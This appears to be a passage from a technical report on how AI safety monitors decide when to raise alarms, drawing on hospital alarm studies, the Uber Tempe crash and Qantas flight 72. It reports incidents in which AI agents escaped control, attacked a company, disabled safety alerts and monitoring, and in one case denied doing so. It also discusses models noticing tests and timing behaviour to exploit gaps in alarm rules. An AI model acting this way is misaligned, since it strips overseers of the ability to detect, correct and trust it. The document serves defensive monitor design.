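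AUROC is the wrong measure for that comparison. In an exploratory experiment on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection much worse, so the experiment shows that AUROC and detection at a given setting can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't justify training probes this way in general.

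Trying many rules on the same runs weakens the guarantee, because a designer who tests ten combinations of k and n and keeps the best can choose one that looked good by luck. The designer can instead choose the rule on separate runs, or require 99.5% confidence for each of the ten limits so that all ten hold together with at least 95% confidence. For a 5% limit, the second option raises the minimum number of normal runs from 59 to 104.

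The designer also has to decide what counts as one run. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case instead of ten, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. Ten attempts give each safe case ten chances to produce a high score, so the threshold has to be higher. If an agent may retry a task after failing, the threshold has to be set on the whole series of attempts.

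A persistence requirement removes isolated false flags, but it doesn't protect against a change in the runs themselves. If a new kind of task raises the scores for a whole run, the flags will persist and trigger the alarm. Gao's 18.7% came from a monitor that checked each attempt only once, so it doesn't show how a persistence rule would have performed. Dubey's 75% did come from a monitor with persistence built in, a CUSUM.

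### How long real incidents lasted

Reports of real incidents describe harm that arose without researchers injecting it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki for roughly two months. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number of posts at about 17,000, or nearly 300 a day, on a site that had taken about 20 edits in the previous decade. An episode this long would leave enough time for an alarm under any sensible persistence requirement, provided that the posts raised the monitor's scores and that the monitor added up evidence across runs. If each agent posted only a few times, a monitor that started afresh with every run would have had only a few chances to observe each agent.

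In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the agents' persistence among its lessons, calling it valuable but able to amplify misalignment. Persistence also gives a monitor more chances to catch an agent, because it produces long series of suspicious steps, which CUSUM and similar rules detect most easily.

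TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026), by contrast, describes an agent that disabled automatic alerts. One command may be enough to do that, and a monitor that depends on those alerts can't use any evidence that comes afterwards. The rule therefore has to respond to such an act on the first look.

Sometimes the delay in catching an incident has little to do with how many flags a monitor waits for. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, two of which it classed as critical. OpenAI did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Waiting for two or three more flags would have added almost nothing to a delay of that size. The harm may never have raised a monitor's score, or nobody may have looked at the alarm.

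Step counts do not seem to be public for the wiki posts, the two critical incidents or the disabled alerts. Months and posts can't replace them, because one run may contain many posts and a month may contain thousands of runs. The problem is wider than OpenAI. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* assembles 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models, and notes that the public material often contains very limited information. Nobody can therefore calculate what share of known incidents a rule with k = 3 would have caught. For each incident, a developer that keeps full logs could publish the step at which the harm began, the step at which it became irreversible and the step of the first flag, without revealing anything sensitive.

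The published incidents are also a biased sample, because someone had to notice them, and a two-month episode with 17,000 posts is easier to notice than a single harmful command. Even if the reports gave complete step counts, they would probably overstate how long harmful behavior usually lasts.

### Whether models notice tests and monitors

Researchers can avoid that bias by planting harm in tests, so that they know exactly when it begins. But a model may behave differently when it treats a situation as a possible test than when it treats it as real. During tests, some of Anthropic's Claude models have produced text saying that they might be in a test. The more often a model does this, the less reliably its test results predict its behaviour in real use.

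If a developer tests two models in an enclosed environment containing passwords the models are not meant to use, the newer model might use them in far fewer scenarios. It may have improved, or it may have recognised more of the scenarios as tests, and the two rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. A count of scenarios also doesn't show how many steps each episode lasted.

A persistence rule may be miscalibrated if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. A designer might find in tests that harmful episodes last at least six steps, and so choose a rule that requires four. But if the model holds back when it suspects a test, the sampled episodes come mostly from runs where it didn't suspect one, and their length may be a poor guide to the length of episodes in deployment. Normal runs recorded during real use don't have this problem, so estimates of false alarms are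 more reliable than estimates of detection.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without knowing the alarm rule, such as whether the monitor needs two flags or averages over sixteen checks. Its suspicion therefore does not show that it exploits the rule, and the worst-case limits for an agent that knows the rule remain a precaution.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied having done so. This doesn't establish that they wanted to escape notice, since an agent could switch off an alert because it interfered with its task. But a rule's calculated false-alarm rate and detection delay are guaranteed only while the rule keeps running with the settings its designer chose, and an agent with permission to change those settings can void the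 guarantees in one step.

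## Evidence from hospitals, an airliner and a self-driving car

A hospital's bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen saturation (the share of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen). The simplest design sounds an alarm as soon as a reading crosses a limit. With a delay added, the alarm sounds only if the readings stay beyond the limit for the whole delay, which is debouncing by the clock. Researchers can time every alarm on a ward, so hospital studies include the durations that most AI incident reports lack.

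### Delays of 14 and 19 seconds in intensive care

*Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) reprints a 2009 study by Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow. On each of 24 days, an observer chose one patient on a ventilator in a 12-bed intensive care unit in Utah. For about nine hours, the observer logged every alarm, everyone who entered the room and what they did there. The study recorded 1,214 alarms in 200 hours, about six an hour.

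The researchers called an alarm effective if a qualified person acted on it within five minutes of its end, which happened for 23% of alarms. Only 5% of alarms led to action on the patient, and the other 18% concerned equipment, such as an infusion pump that needed restarting. Staff who were present ignored 41% of alarms. The remaining 36%, which the researchers called ineffective, sounded when no qualified person was in the room, and none came.

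Half of the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less. From the recorded durations, the researchers calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed 51.3% of the ignored and ineffective alarms, and a 19-second delay 67.1%. They also proposed that monitors detect routine care, such as washing a patient or suctioning the airway, and sound no alarms during it. Combined with the 19-second delay, this would have cut the ignored and ineffective alarms from 934 to 274, compared with about 307 for the delay alone.

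Those percentages exclude the effective alarms, but the durations allow a rough estimate of how many of them a delay would have affected. About 548 of all the alarms lasted less than 15 seconds. The 14-second delay would have removed 479 ignored or ineffective alarms, so up to about 69 of the 280 effective ones (a quarter) were also that short. Not all of these would have been lost, because more than half of the effective alarms came from infusion and feeding pumps, which keep sounding until someone intervenes. A delay would only have postponed those. Other alarms were short because a nurse fixed the problem quickly. But an alarm that stopped by itself after ten seconds would never have sounded, even if it had led someone to check the patient.

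The categories also record what the staff did, which may differ from what the patient needed. If nurses have stopped trusting a monitor, they will ignore some real warnings, and the study counts those among the alarms a delay could usefully remove. The researchers never tried the delay on a working monitor, so they couldn't measure the main benefit they hoped for, a faster response to the remaining alarms.

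Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, wrote that the delay might be safe if the monitor still sounded at once when the patient's heart or breathing stopped.

### The delay and the limit

In *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*, Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015) simulated delays on a much larger set of recordings, 94,575 hours from 3,430 patients on general wards. They worked for Sotera Wireless, which made the monitors. The table gives their projected number of low-oxygen alarms per patient per day.

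| Delay | Limit 85% | Limit 87% | Limit 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 4.8 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 3.7 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

Doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds at a limit of 85% removes 44% of the alarms. Lowering the limit from 87 to 85% with a 20-second delay removes 61%. A small change in the threshold can therefore have a larger effect than a large change in the persistence requirement, as it did on factory control charts. Which change is safer depends on whether short, deep drops in oxygen harm patients more than long, shallow ones, which can't be learned from alarm counts. Welch and colleagues did not check whether the alarms they suppressed had called for action. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings*, which examines delays in intensive care, also does not assess the risk of missing or delaying true alarms.

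Welch and colleagues chose delays of five seconds for an extreme heart rate, 30 for low oxygen, 60 for blood pressure and 120 for an abnormal breathing rate. At one hospital, 95% of the alarms for fast breathing would have ended by themselves within the 120 seconds.

Welch and colleagues then tested the settings on 36 patients at another hospital. The simulation had projected 10.3 alarms per patient per day, and the new hospital's data gave 10.6. They took this as evidence that their database represents general wards well, but the agreement is partly luck, because two large differences offset each other in the total. The new hospital had less than a third as many heart-rate alarms as projected and four times as many blood-pressure alarms. The team attributes the differences to improved sensor software and to more patients having their blood pressure monitored.

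A delay of several seconds also removes few alarms when measurements are far apart. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that ten more seconds of delay could remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms, but only 11% of alarms for low blood pressure. An inflatable cuff measures blood pressure at intervals, so a low reading probably stands until the next measurement, even if the drop was brief. Similarly, an AI monitor that checks once per tool call might make no new checks during a ten-second delay.

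### Signals that outlast any delay

In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms from 49 premature babies in a Kenyan newborn unit. Of these alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The researchers recommend longer alarm delays but didn't test them. Their monitors' default settings already included a 15-second delay and averaged readings over eight seconds, yet the median baby had nine audible alarms an hour.

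The alarm limits caused much of the problem. Half of all oxygen readings were outside them, mostly above the upper limit of 96%. That limit exists because too much supplemental oxygen can harm a premature baby. The study's protocol recommended switching off the upper limit for babies who breathed ordinary air, but staff did not do so consistently. Healthy readings of 98 or 99% can last for hours, so no practical delay would filter them out. Persistent harmless signals also cause the false alarms of language-model probes on long technical conversations.

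### What averaging hides and what it creates

Oxygen monitors also average their readings. In *A Conversion Formula for Comparing Pulse Oximeter Desaturation Rates*, Vagedes, Bialkowski and colleagues (2014) measured how averaging affects short drops in those readings. They reprocessed 170 hours of raw sensor data from 12 premature babies with seven averaging times from three to 16 seconds. Because the raw data stayed the same, any difference in the results came from the averaging. The studies of token-level guards lack this controlled comparison.

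If D₁ is the number of drops per hour with averaging time T₁, the number with averaging time T₂ is approximately

D₂ = D₁ (T₂/T₁)ᶜ,

where the exponent c depends on how deep and how long a drop must be to count. For drops below 80% of any length, c is −1.08. Averaging over 16 seconds instead of three therefore cuts the count to about a sixth. Nothing about the babies has changed, but five out of six drops have disappeared from the record.

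For long drops, the exponent is positive, because averaging merges several short drops into one long one. Averaging over 16 seconds instead of three gives about 30% more drops that last at least 20 seconds, and 75% more that last at least 30 seconds. In one recording that Vagedes and colleagues show, three-second averaging gives six separate drops, ten-second averaging gives three, and 16-second averaging gives one. If an alarm also required a drop to last 15 seconds, it would sound only with the 16-second average.

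Averaging a signal before applying a delay can thus preserve an intermittent signal that the delay alone would discard, but it can also erase an isolated burst so that the delay never starts. In an earlier study with three-second averaging, 96% of the babies' drops lasted less than 20 seconds. Vagedes and colleagues suggest averaging over about ten seconds in intensive care, where needless alarms wear down the staff, and three seconds in sleep studies, where short drops matter. *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* describes the same tradeoff in a newborn unit, where longer averaging reduces alarms but may mask fluctuations.

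### A hospital that changed its monitors

Yang and colleagues (2025) reprogrammed the monitors in two units of a children's hospital to use a hierarchy of delays and conditions for oxygen alarms. Philips' *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (2026) summarises their results. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in the intensive care unit and by 82% in the acute care unit, and a 74% reduction remained after two years. Nurses reported fewer needless alarms and said they could respond better to the meaningful ones.

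Resuscitation calls, emergency transfers to intensive care and deaths did not increase. This is the most direct evidence here that a hospital can remove most alarms without obvious harm, but such events are so rare that a before-and-after comparison in one hospital could easily miss a moderate increase. Suppose a unit had ten emergencies in the year before a change and 15 in the year after. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about four times in ten, even if the true rate had stayed the same. The hospital also changed the limits for breathing rate and for extra heartbeats, so the drop in alarms can't be attributed to the delays alone. Philips also has a financial interest in the result because it sells patient monitors.

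Industrial plants use the same device under the name *delay timer*. An on-delay timer raises the alarm only after a set number of consecutive readings outside the limit, and an off-delay timer clears it only after a set number back inside. *On Expected Detection Delays for Alarm Systems with Deadbands and Delay-Timers* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) calculates the average detection delay of these timers with Markov chains, the method used earlier for rules that count flags. The result helps an engineer choose a timer, but like the hospital simulations, it doesn't measure what happens to people when an alarm comes late.

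### Tempe, 2018: one second of suppressed braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data, and the table follows its account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

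| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Object's label | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | first detection, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
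| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | suppression ends; warning sound and gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | none recorded | operator takes the wheel |

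Uber called the one-second wait "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would have taken harder braking than the system's limits allowed. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber introduced the wait because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. It was a persistence requirement, since the car would respond only if the hazard was still there a second later. But the system didn't alert the operator when the wait began, and the wait ended only 0.2 seconds before impact.

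The suppression probably affected the outcome less than its length suggests. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but a separate limit controlled how quickly braking could increase, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that if the system had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, under the same limits, the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the looser limit on braking increases that Uber adopted afterwards, the speed would have been about 22 mph.

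The larger loss came earlier. By the same kind of calculation, if the car had recognised the collision course a little over two seconds before impact, it could have stopped within its own limits, with no need for emergency braking and so no suppression. The sensors had detected the woman more than three seconds before that point, but the system predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. After each change it treated her as a new object and, until just before the crash, usually as a stationary one, even though the sensors were tracking a solid object moving steadily towards the car's lane throughout. A debounced monitor loses its count in the same way when one look goes unflagged.

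Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators regularly encountered them.

The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where designers expect false alarms. It objected mainly to combining the pause with another rule, under which the car did not brake hard if a crash was unavoidable, even though braking would have made the crash less severe. After the one-second pause, the system therefore sounded a warning and planned only a gradual slowdown.

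The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. A television show streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip had been a distraction. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. Contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages. The investigators also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

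Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because a slower car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. A one-second delay therefore matters more for a system that can brake hard at once than for Uber's, which could have done little with the extra second because its braking was limited.

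After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression in steps, tested the effect and then removed the suppression. The car now braked hard even if it could only soften a collision. It also kept an object's history when the object's label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and left Volvo's braking system on. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software braked more than four seconds before the original point of impact and avoided the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with 45 mph before. We therefore don't know whether the suppression prevented many false alarms at the higher speed.

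### Qantas 72, 2008: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down twice. The first dive threw people and objects against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report, *In-flight Upset, 154 km West of Learmonth*, in 2011.

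The aircraft had three units that measured its motion through the air, including its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down to prevent a stall. One unit had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, some above 50 degrees when the true angle was around two.

The computers had two protections against such errors. If the value from one of the two units they normally used differed too much from the median of all three, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a unit's value stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.

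A single short spike was therefore harmless because it ended during the hold, and so was a lasting error, because the computers rejected the unit. But when the hold ended, the computers went back to the current readings. If another spike was present at that moment, 1.2 seconds after the first, they treated it as genuine. Neither spike had lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit, so they reacted to a stall that wasn't happening.

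The unit's spikes were an accidental example of the intermittent signal described in the theory of bursts. They began about two minutes before the first dive, and the computers filtered out each one without counting it towards rejecting the unit. The computers did not reject the unit even after the first dive, and the second followed less than three minutes later. Counting separate deviations within a one-minute window would have produced plenty of evidence against the unit before anyone was hurt.

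Airbus redesigned how the computers process angle of attack. It dropped the hold, added a check for oscillating values, and made the computers reject a unit for the rest of the flight once it fails that check. This last change is a form of latching, which is easy to justify on an airliner because two other units remain. An AI service that permanently rejected one of its parts after a few odd readings might have no spare.

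### Accidents without an adversary

The two accidents differ from most of the cases that worry designers of AI monitors because nobody was trying to get past the rule. The woman in Tempe knew nothing about the car's labels, and the timing of the faulty unit's spikes was accidental. The Qantas case shows that the gap in a filter can open by chance. According to the ATSB, investigators knew of only three unit failures of this kind in more than 128 million hours of operation, and only one had caused a dive. That rarity doesn't indicate how often an agent that knew the rule and could choose its timing would exploit such a gap.

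The Airbus filter also differed from an alarm in that it decided which measurements the flight computers would use. Its failure let false data in, whereas a monitor that waits too long lets harmful behaviour continue. The closest counterpart in an AI monitor is a step that cleans up the scores before they reach the alarm rule, for instance by replacing an outlier with the previous score. If outliers arrive at certain intervals, such a step can hide a burst or pass on a false one, even if the alarm rule is well chosen.

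Accident reports also leave out the harm that filters prevent. The hold on the A330 presumably dealt with many single spikes on flights that nobody investigated because nothing went wrong. False braking can hurt people too. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking, but a designer would have reason to worry about it. To judge the one-second wait fairly, Uber would have needed a log of every time it began, recording whether the hazard was real and what immediate braking would have done.

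## Rules that combine fast and slow alarms

A monitor can combine a slow rule that waits for repeated flags with a fast rule that reacts to a single look, and raise an alarm when either is met. The fast rule usually adds few false alarms. In the running example, where 1% of normal looks produce independent flags, a single-flag rule raises 10,000 false alarms per million normal looks and a two-in-a-row rule raises 99. Suppose the designer adds an immediate alarm for any score so high that only one normal look in 20,000 reaches it. That adds 50 false alarms, for a total of about 149, so the combined rule keeps more than 99% of the reduction.

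The fast alarm raises few false alarms only if extreme scores are as rare on normal behaviour as assumed. If one normal look in 500 scored that high, the fast alarm alone would raise 2,000 false alarms per million normal looks. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most one in 20,000, the designer needs about 60,000 independent normal looks with no such score.

Adding a fast alarm to a debounced monitor lets it catch a strong burst that lasts one look, but it still responds poorly to alternating and sub-threshold signals. CUSUM handles those signals better than debouncing does, so it is a better choice to combine with the fast alarm.

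### Splitting the false-alarm budget

Lucas (1982) evaluated the combination of a CUSUM and a single-reading limit in *Combined Shewhart-CUSUM Quality Control Schemes*. The CUSUM detects small shifts quickly, and the single-reading limit speeds up the detection of large ones. Lucas found that the pair performs about as well as the parabolic CUSUM, a more complicated chart that has to store several past readings.

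If a designer wants γ = 10,000 overall and splits the false alarms equally, each part may raise one every 20,000 looks. With independent, normally distributed scores, the single-look threshold rises from 3.72 to 3.89 standard deviations. By Lorden's formula, the CUSUM's delay for a shift of one standard deviation rises from 18.4 to 19.8 looks. The formula overstates both delays. With alarm heights that give the intended γ, they are about 15 and 16.4 looks, but the increase is still 1.4 looks. The threshold and delay rise so little because halving a part's share of the false alarms adds only log 2 to the evidence required for an alarm.

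The next table compares the combination with its parts. Every rule has a γ of about 10,000. The CUSUM is built for strength 1, and its total is zero when the harm begins. The last row adds a mean of the last three scores and gives each part a third of the false alarms. The figures are approximate.

| Rule | Delay, lasting shift of 1 | One look, strength 5 | Three looks, strength 3 | Three looks, strength 2 |
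|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single look | 305 | 90% | 55% | 12% |
| CUSUM | 15 | under 1% | 53% | 5% |
| Single look and CUSUM | 16 | 87% | 53% | 9% |
| Single look, CUSUM and three-look mean | 16 | 84% | 90% | 32% |

The pair keeps most of each rule's strengths but does not help with moderate bursts. It misses almost half of the three-look bursts at strength 3 and about nine in ten at strength 2, because each score is too low for the fast rule and the burst is too short for the slow one. The three-look mean misses far fewer of these bursts, with little loss in the other columns. It still misses about two thirds of the strength-2 bursts, and no rule with this γ could catch many more than half of them.

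The two rules need not split the false alarms equally. If the single-look rule gets only a tenth of them, its threshold rises to 4.26 and it catches 77% of one-look bursts at strength 5 instead of 87%. In return, the CUSUM's delay falls by little more than one look. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, recommend an even more uneven split for factories. They suggest adding single-reading limits of 4.0 to 4.5 standard deviations to a moving average with 500 readings between false alarms. A limit of 4.0 on both sides produces a false alarm about once in 15,800 readings, or roughly 3% of the total. That suits a factory concerned mainly with lasting shifts, but a designer worried about irreversible acts would want to give the fast rule a larger share.

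Lucas and Saccucci also advise against the combination when a process produces occasional outliers. They suggest ignoring a single reading beyond about four standard deviations and raising an alarm only if the next one is also that extreme. A safety monitor that did this would miss the one-reading bursts that the fast rule was meant to catch. However, they don't recommend such protection as a routine measure, because outliers are themselves a sign of quality problems that need fixing. This advice suits safety monitors better. If harmless text sometimes gets an extreme score, improving the scoring is safer than ignoring extreme scores.

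### Several window lengths at once

A designer who doesn't know how long harm will last can add rules, each suited to harm of a different length or strength. Abeygunawardana (2007), in *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes*, simulated how this affects false alarms. A CUSUM and a single-reading limit that each averaged 1,000 readings between false alarms averaged 510 when combined. If their false alarms had never coincided, the average would have been about 500. Adding a second CUSUM lowered the simulated average from 510 to 384, but charts added beyond the fifth made little difference.

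The penalty for combining charts levels off because they all use the same data, so one unusual stretch tends to set off several at once. Four CUSUMs and a single-reading limit each had to average 1,115 readings between false alarms for the combination to average 370. If their false-alarm rates had added up, each would have had to average 1,850. By Lorden's formula, making each part three times as strict delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by about 2.2 readings.

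Abeygunawardana found that a simultaneous scheme is better at detecting a range of shifts, while a single CUSUM is still best for the shift it was designed to detect. The simulations used lasting shifts in independent, normally distributed readings, so they are better evidence for the false-alarm accounting than for any claim about bursts.

Computation is rarely an obstacle to combining fast and slow alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* runs several window sizes in parallel to estimate an unknown harmful distribution. Its windows can be much shorter than the detection delay, so it needs at most a tenth of the computation of a windowed version of Lorden's method.

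### A second check in place of a wait

After a first flag, debouncing waits for the same monitor to look again. The designer could instead have a second, more accurate monitor check the flag immediately. Suppose that, in the running example, the second monitor rejects 99% of false flags and confirms 95% of real ones. False alarms then occur once every 10,000 looks, about as rarely as when two flags in a row are required, but the system catches 76% of one-look bursts instead of about 1.6%.

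Constitutional Classifiers++ screens all traffic with one classifier and escalates some of it to a second. In an earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues used a small language model for the first stage and sent about 10% of traffic to a model roughly three times as large. The production version uses a linear probe for the first stage. The probe escalated about 5.5% of a month's real traffic, and only about one escalation in 110 led to a refusal. For each escalated exchange, the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier.

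The second stage is useful because it makes different mistakes from the first. On attempted attacks, the scores of two external classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of an external classifier. A second check by the same monitor is often not independent in this way, because whatever caused the first false flag may still be in the text.

The drawback is mostly the computation required, which turned out to be small. The production system uses about 3.5% of the computation of the previous generation of classifiers, partly because a probe takes almost no computation to run. In the earlier two-stage version, the first stage was a language model and accounted for about 77% of the computation, even though it was the smaller model.

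The second stage can't catch anything that the first fails to escalate, so the first stage needs a low threshold and a score that responds quickly. Because the probe uses an exponential moving average, a very short burst might never reach the second classifier. A designer could cover such bursts by also escalating on the highest unsmoothed score, but this would lead to more second-stage checks.

### Holding output or actions until a score arrives

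A slow alarm does less damage if the system withholds output until the monitor has checked it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off for chatbots. Holding back text until the guard has checked it slows the answer. The system can instead show text immediately, but users may then read something harmful before the guard reacts.

*SentGuard* reduces the delay by checking one sentence while the model writes the next. It estimates the effect by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check. Stopping the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to an answer. Overlapping the checks with writing adds only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because each check finishes before the next chunk does. At 320 tokens per second, the checks fall behind and add 102.5 milliseconds. These figures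 leave out the wait for the first chunk, which takes half a second to write at 20 tokens per second.

Alfano and colleagues measured the delay on a running system. Their clients released each token only after its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users, the median time to the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds when the probe shared a processor with the model. The median time for a whole response rose from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds, or to 3.50 seconds when the probe had its own processor. Many services could probably accept a delay of half a second.

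Holding output also reduces how much harmful text gets out while a guard waits for a persistent signal. If a guard holds the latest two sentences, it can wait for a second flag and still block both. For ten-token sentences at 40 tokens per second, this delays the text by another quarter of a second. But if the harm is confined to one sentence, the second flag never comes and the guard releases the text.

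Kavumba and colleagues start the count earlier by having their guard, StreamGuard, estimate how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. To train it, they had four language models continue partial answers, scored the completed texts and averaged the results. They kept Qwen3Guard's two-in-a-row rule and tested on Qwen3Guard's sentence-labelled answers. StreamGuard raised its alarm by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard. An alarm at the end of a sentence is too late if the reader has already seen that sentence, so forecasting works best when the text is also held briefly before it is shown.

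Holding an agent's actions is harder than holding text. An agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next, so the system can't run the check while the agent continues working. A two-second check on each of 20 actions adds 40 seconds to the run. Designers may prefer to hold only irreversible actions.

### Latching and memory across sessions

A latching guard blocks everything after its first alarm. Alfano and colleagues instead want the alarm to end if the model refuses the harmful request, so the user still receives the refusal.

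At the 5% setting, their probe flagged 0.8% of the chunks in harmless sessions, but 21% of the harmless chunks in sessions that also contained harm. This suggests that latching would mostly withhold harmless text from people who had also asked for something harmful. Some of that text may not have been harmless, because many of the flagged chunks that the researchers read seemed to contain harm that the labelling had missed. Latching would also stop the rest of any harmless session that the probe flagged by mistake. An Airbus that rejects a faulty sensor can use its other sensors, but the user may have no substitute.

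Most monitors discard their accumulated evidence when a session ends. Alfano and colleagues' probe, for instance, starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. Harm spread over many short sessions therefore never builds up enough evidence to trigger a slow rule, however long it continues.

Factory engineers face a similar problem when they restart a process after a repair that may not have worked. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains that they can start the CUSUM at half its alarm height instead of at zero. With an alarm height of 5, this *head start* cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35. The time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

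A monitor could give the same head start to the session that follows a suspicious one. It should not give every session a head start, because the small fall in γ comes from false alarms clustered right after the start. A fall from 465 to 430 means that about 7.5% of restarts lead to an early false alarm. For a one-sided CUSUM with γ = 10,000, the share is a little over 1%, which is still far too high if the monitor restarts thousands of times a day.

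A head start also fades quickly, since each normal look lowers the total. For longer memory, the monitor could reduce each session to one number, such as its highest total, and run a second CUSUM on these numbers, counting each session as one look. The number of false alarms then depends on the number of sessions. If a million users each have one session a day and the second CUSUM has a γ of 10,000 sessions, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day.

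The designer must also decide whether the monitor keeps a running total for each user, agent or website. During the wiki episode, a total for each website could have risen within days even if the total for each agent stayed low. Keeping a total for each user has another drawback, because the total would keep rising for someone whose ordinary work scores high, such as a security researcher. The monitor could prevent this by comparing each session with that person's usual scores, but then a person who behaved harmfully from the start would look normal.

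### How much waiting the possible harm allows

Alarm delays can vary with the danger, as they did in the hospital settings that Welch's team chose. An AI monitor can also vary its delays by comparing the downsides of waiting with those of raising an alarm now.

Let A be the cost of a false alarm and H the harm that could happen before the next look. Let q be the chance, given the evidence so far, that the behaviour is harmful, and r the chance that another look would clear it if it is harmless. Waiting saves A only if the behaviour is harmless and the next look clears it. It costs H if the behaviour is harmful. The monitor should therefore wait only if

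(1−q) × r × A > q × H.

In words, another look is worth waiting for only if the false alarms it avoids are worth more than the harm it may allow.

The next table applies this to the monitor that flags 1% of normal looks and 80% of harmful ones. It assumes that flags are independent and that the prior probability of harmful behaviour is 1 in 1,000. The last column gives the largest H, measured in false alarms, for which waiting is worthwhile.

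| Evidence so far | Chance of harm | Wait if H is below |
|---|---|---|
| One look, no flag | 0.02% | 4,900 false alarms |
| One flag | 7.4% | 12 false alarms |
| Two flags in a row | 86% | 0.15 false alarms |

Suppose a false alarm takes five minutes of a reviewer's time. If an agent makes a bad edit to a file with a saved earlier version, restoring that version takes two minutes, so H is 0.4 false alarms. The monitor should wait after one flag and raise an alarm after two, which is ordinary debouncing.

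Suppose the agent is about to delete the only backup of 1,000 hours of work. The possible harm, H, is then equivalent to 12,000 false alarms. This is above 4,900, the limit beyond which a review is justified even without a flag, so the monitor should hold every such deletion for approval, whatever its score. When H is between 12 and 4,900 false alarms, one flag is enough, and when H is below 12, the monitor should wait for two.

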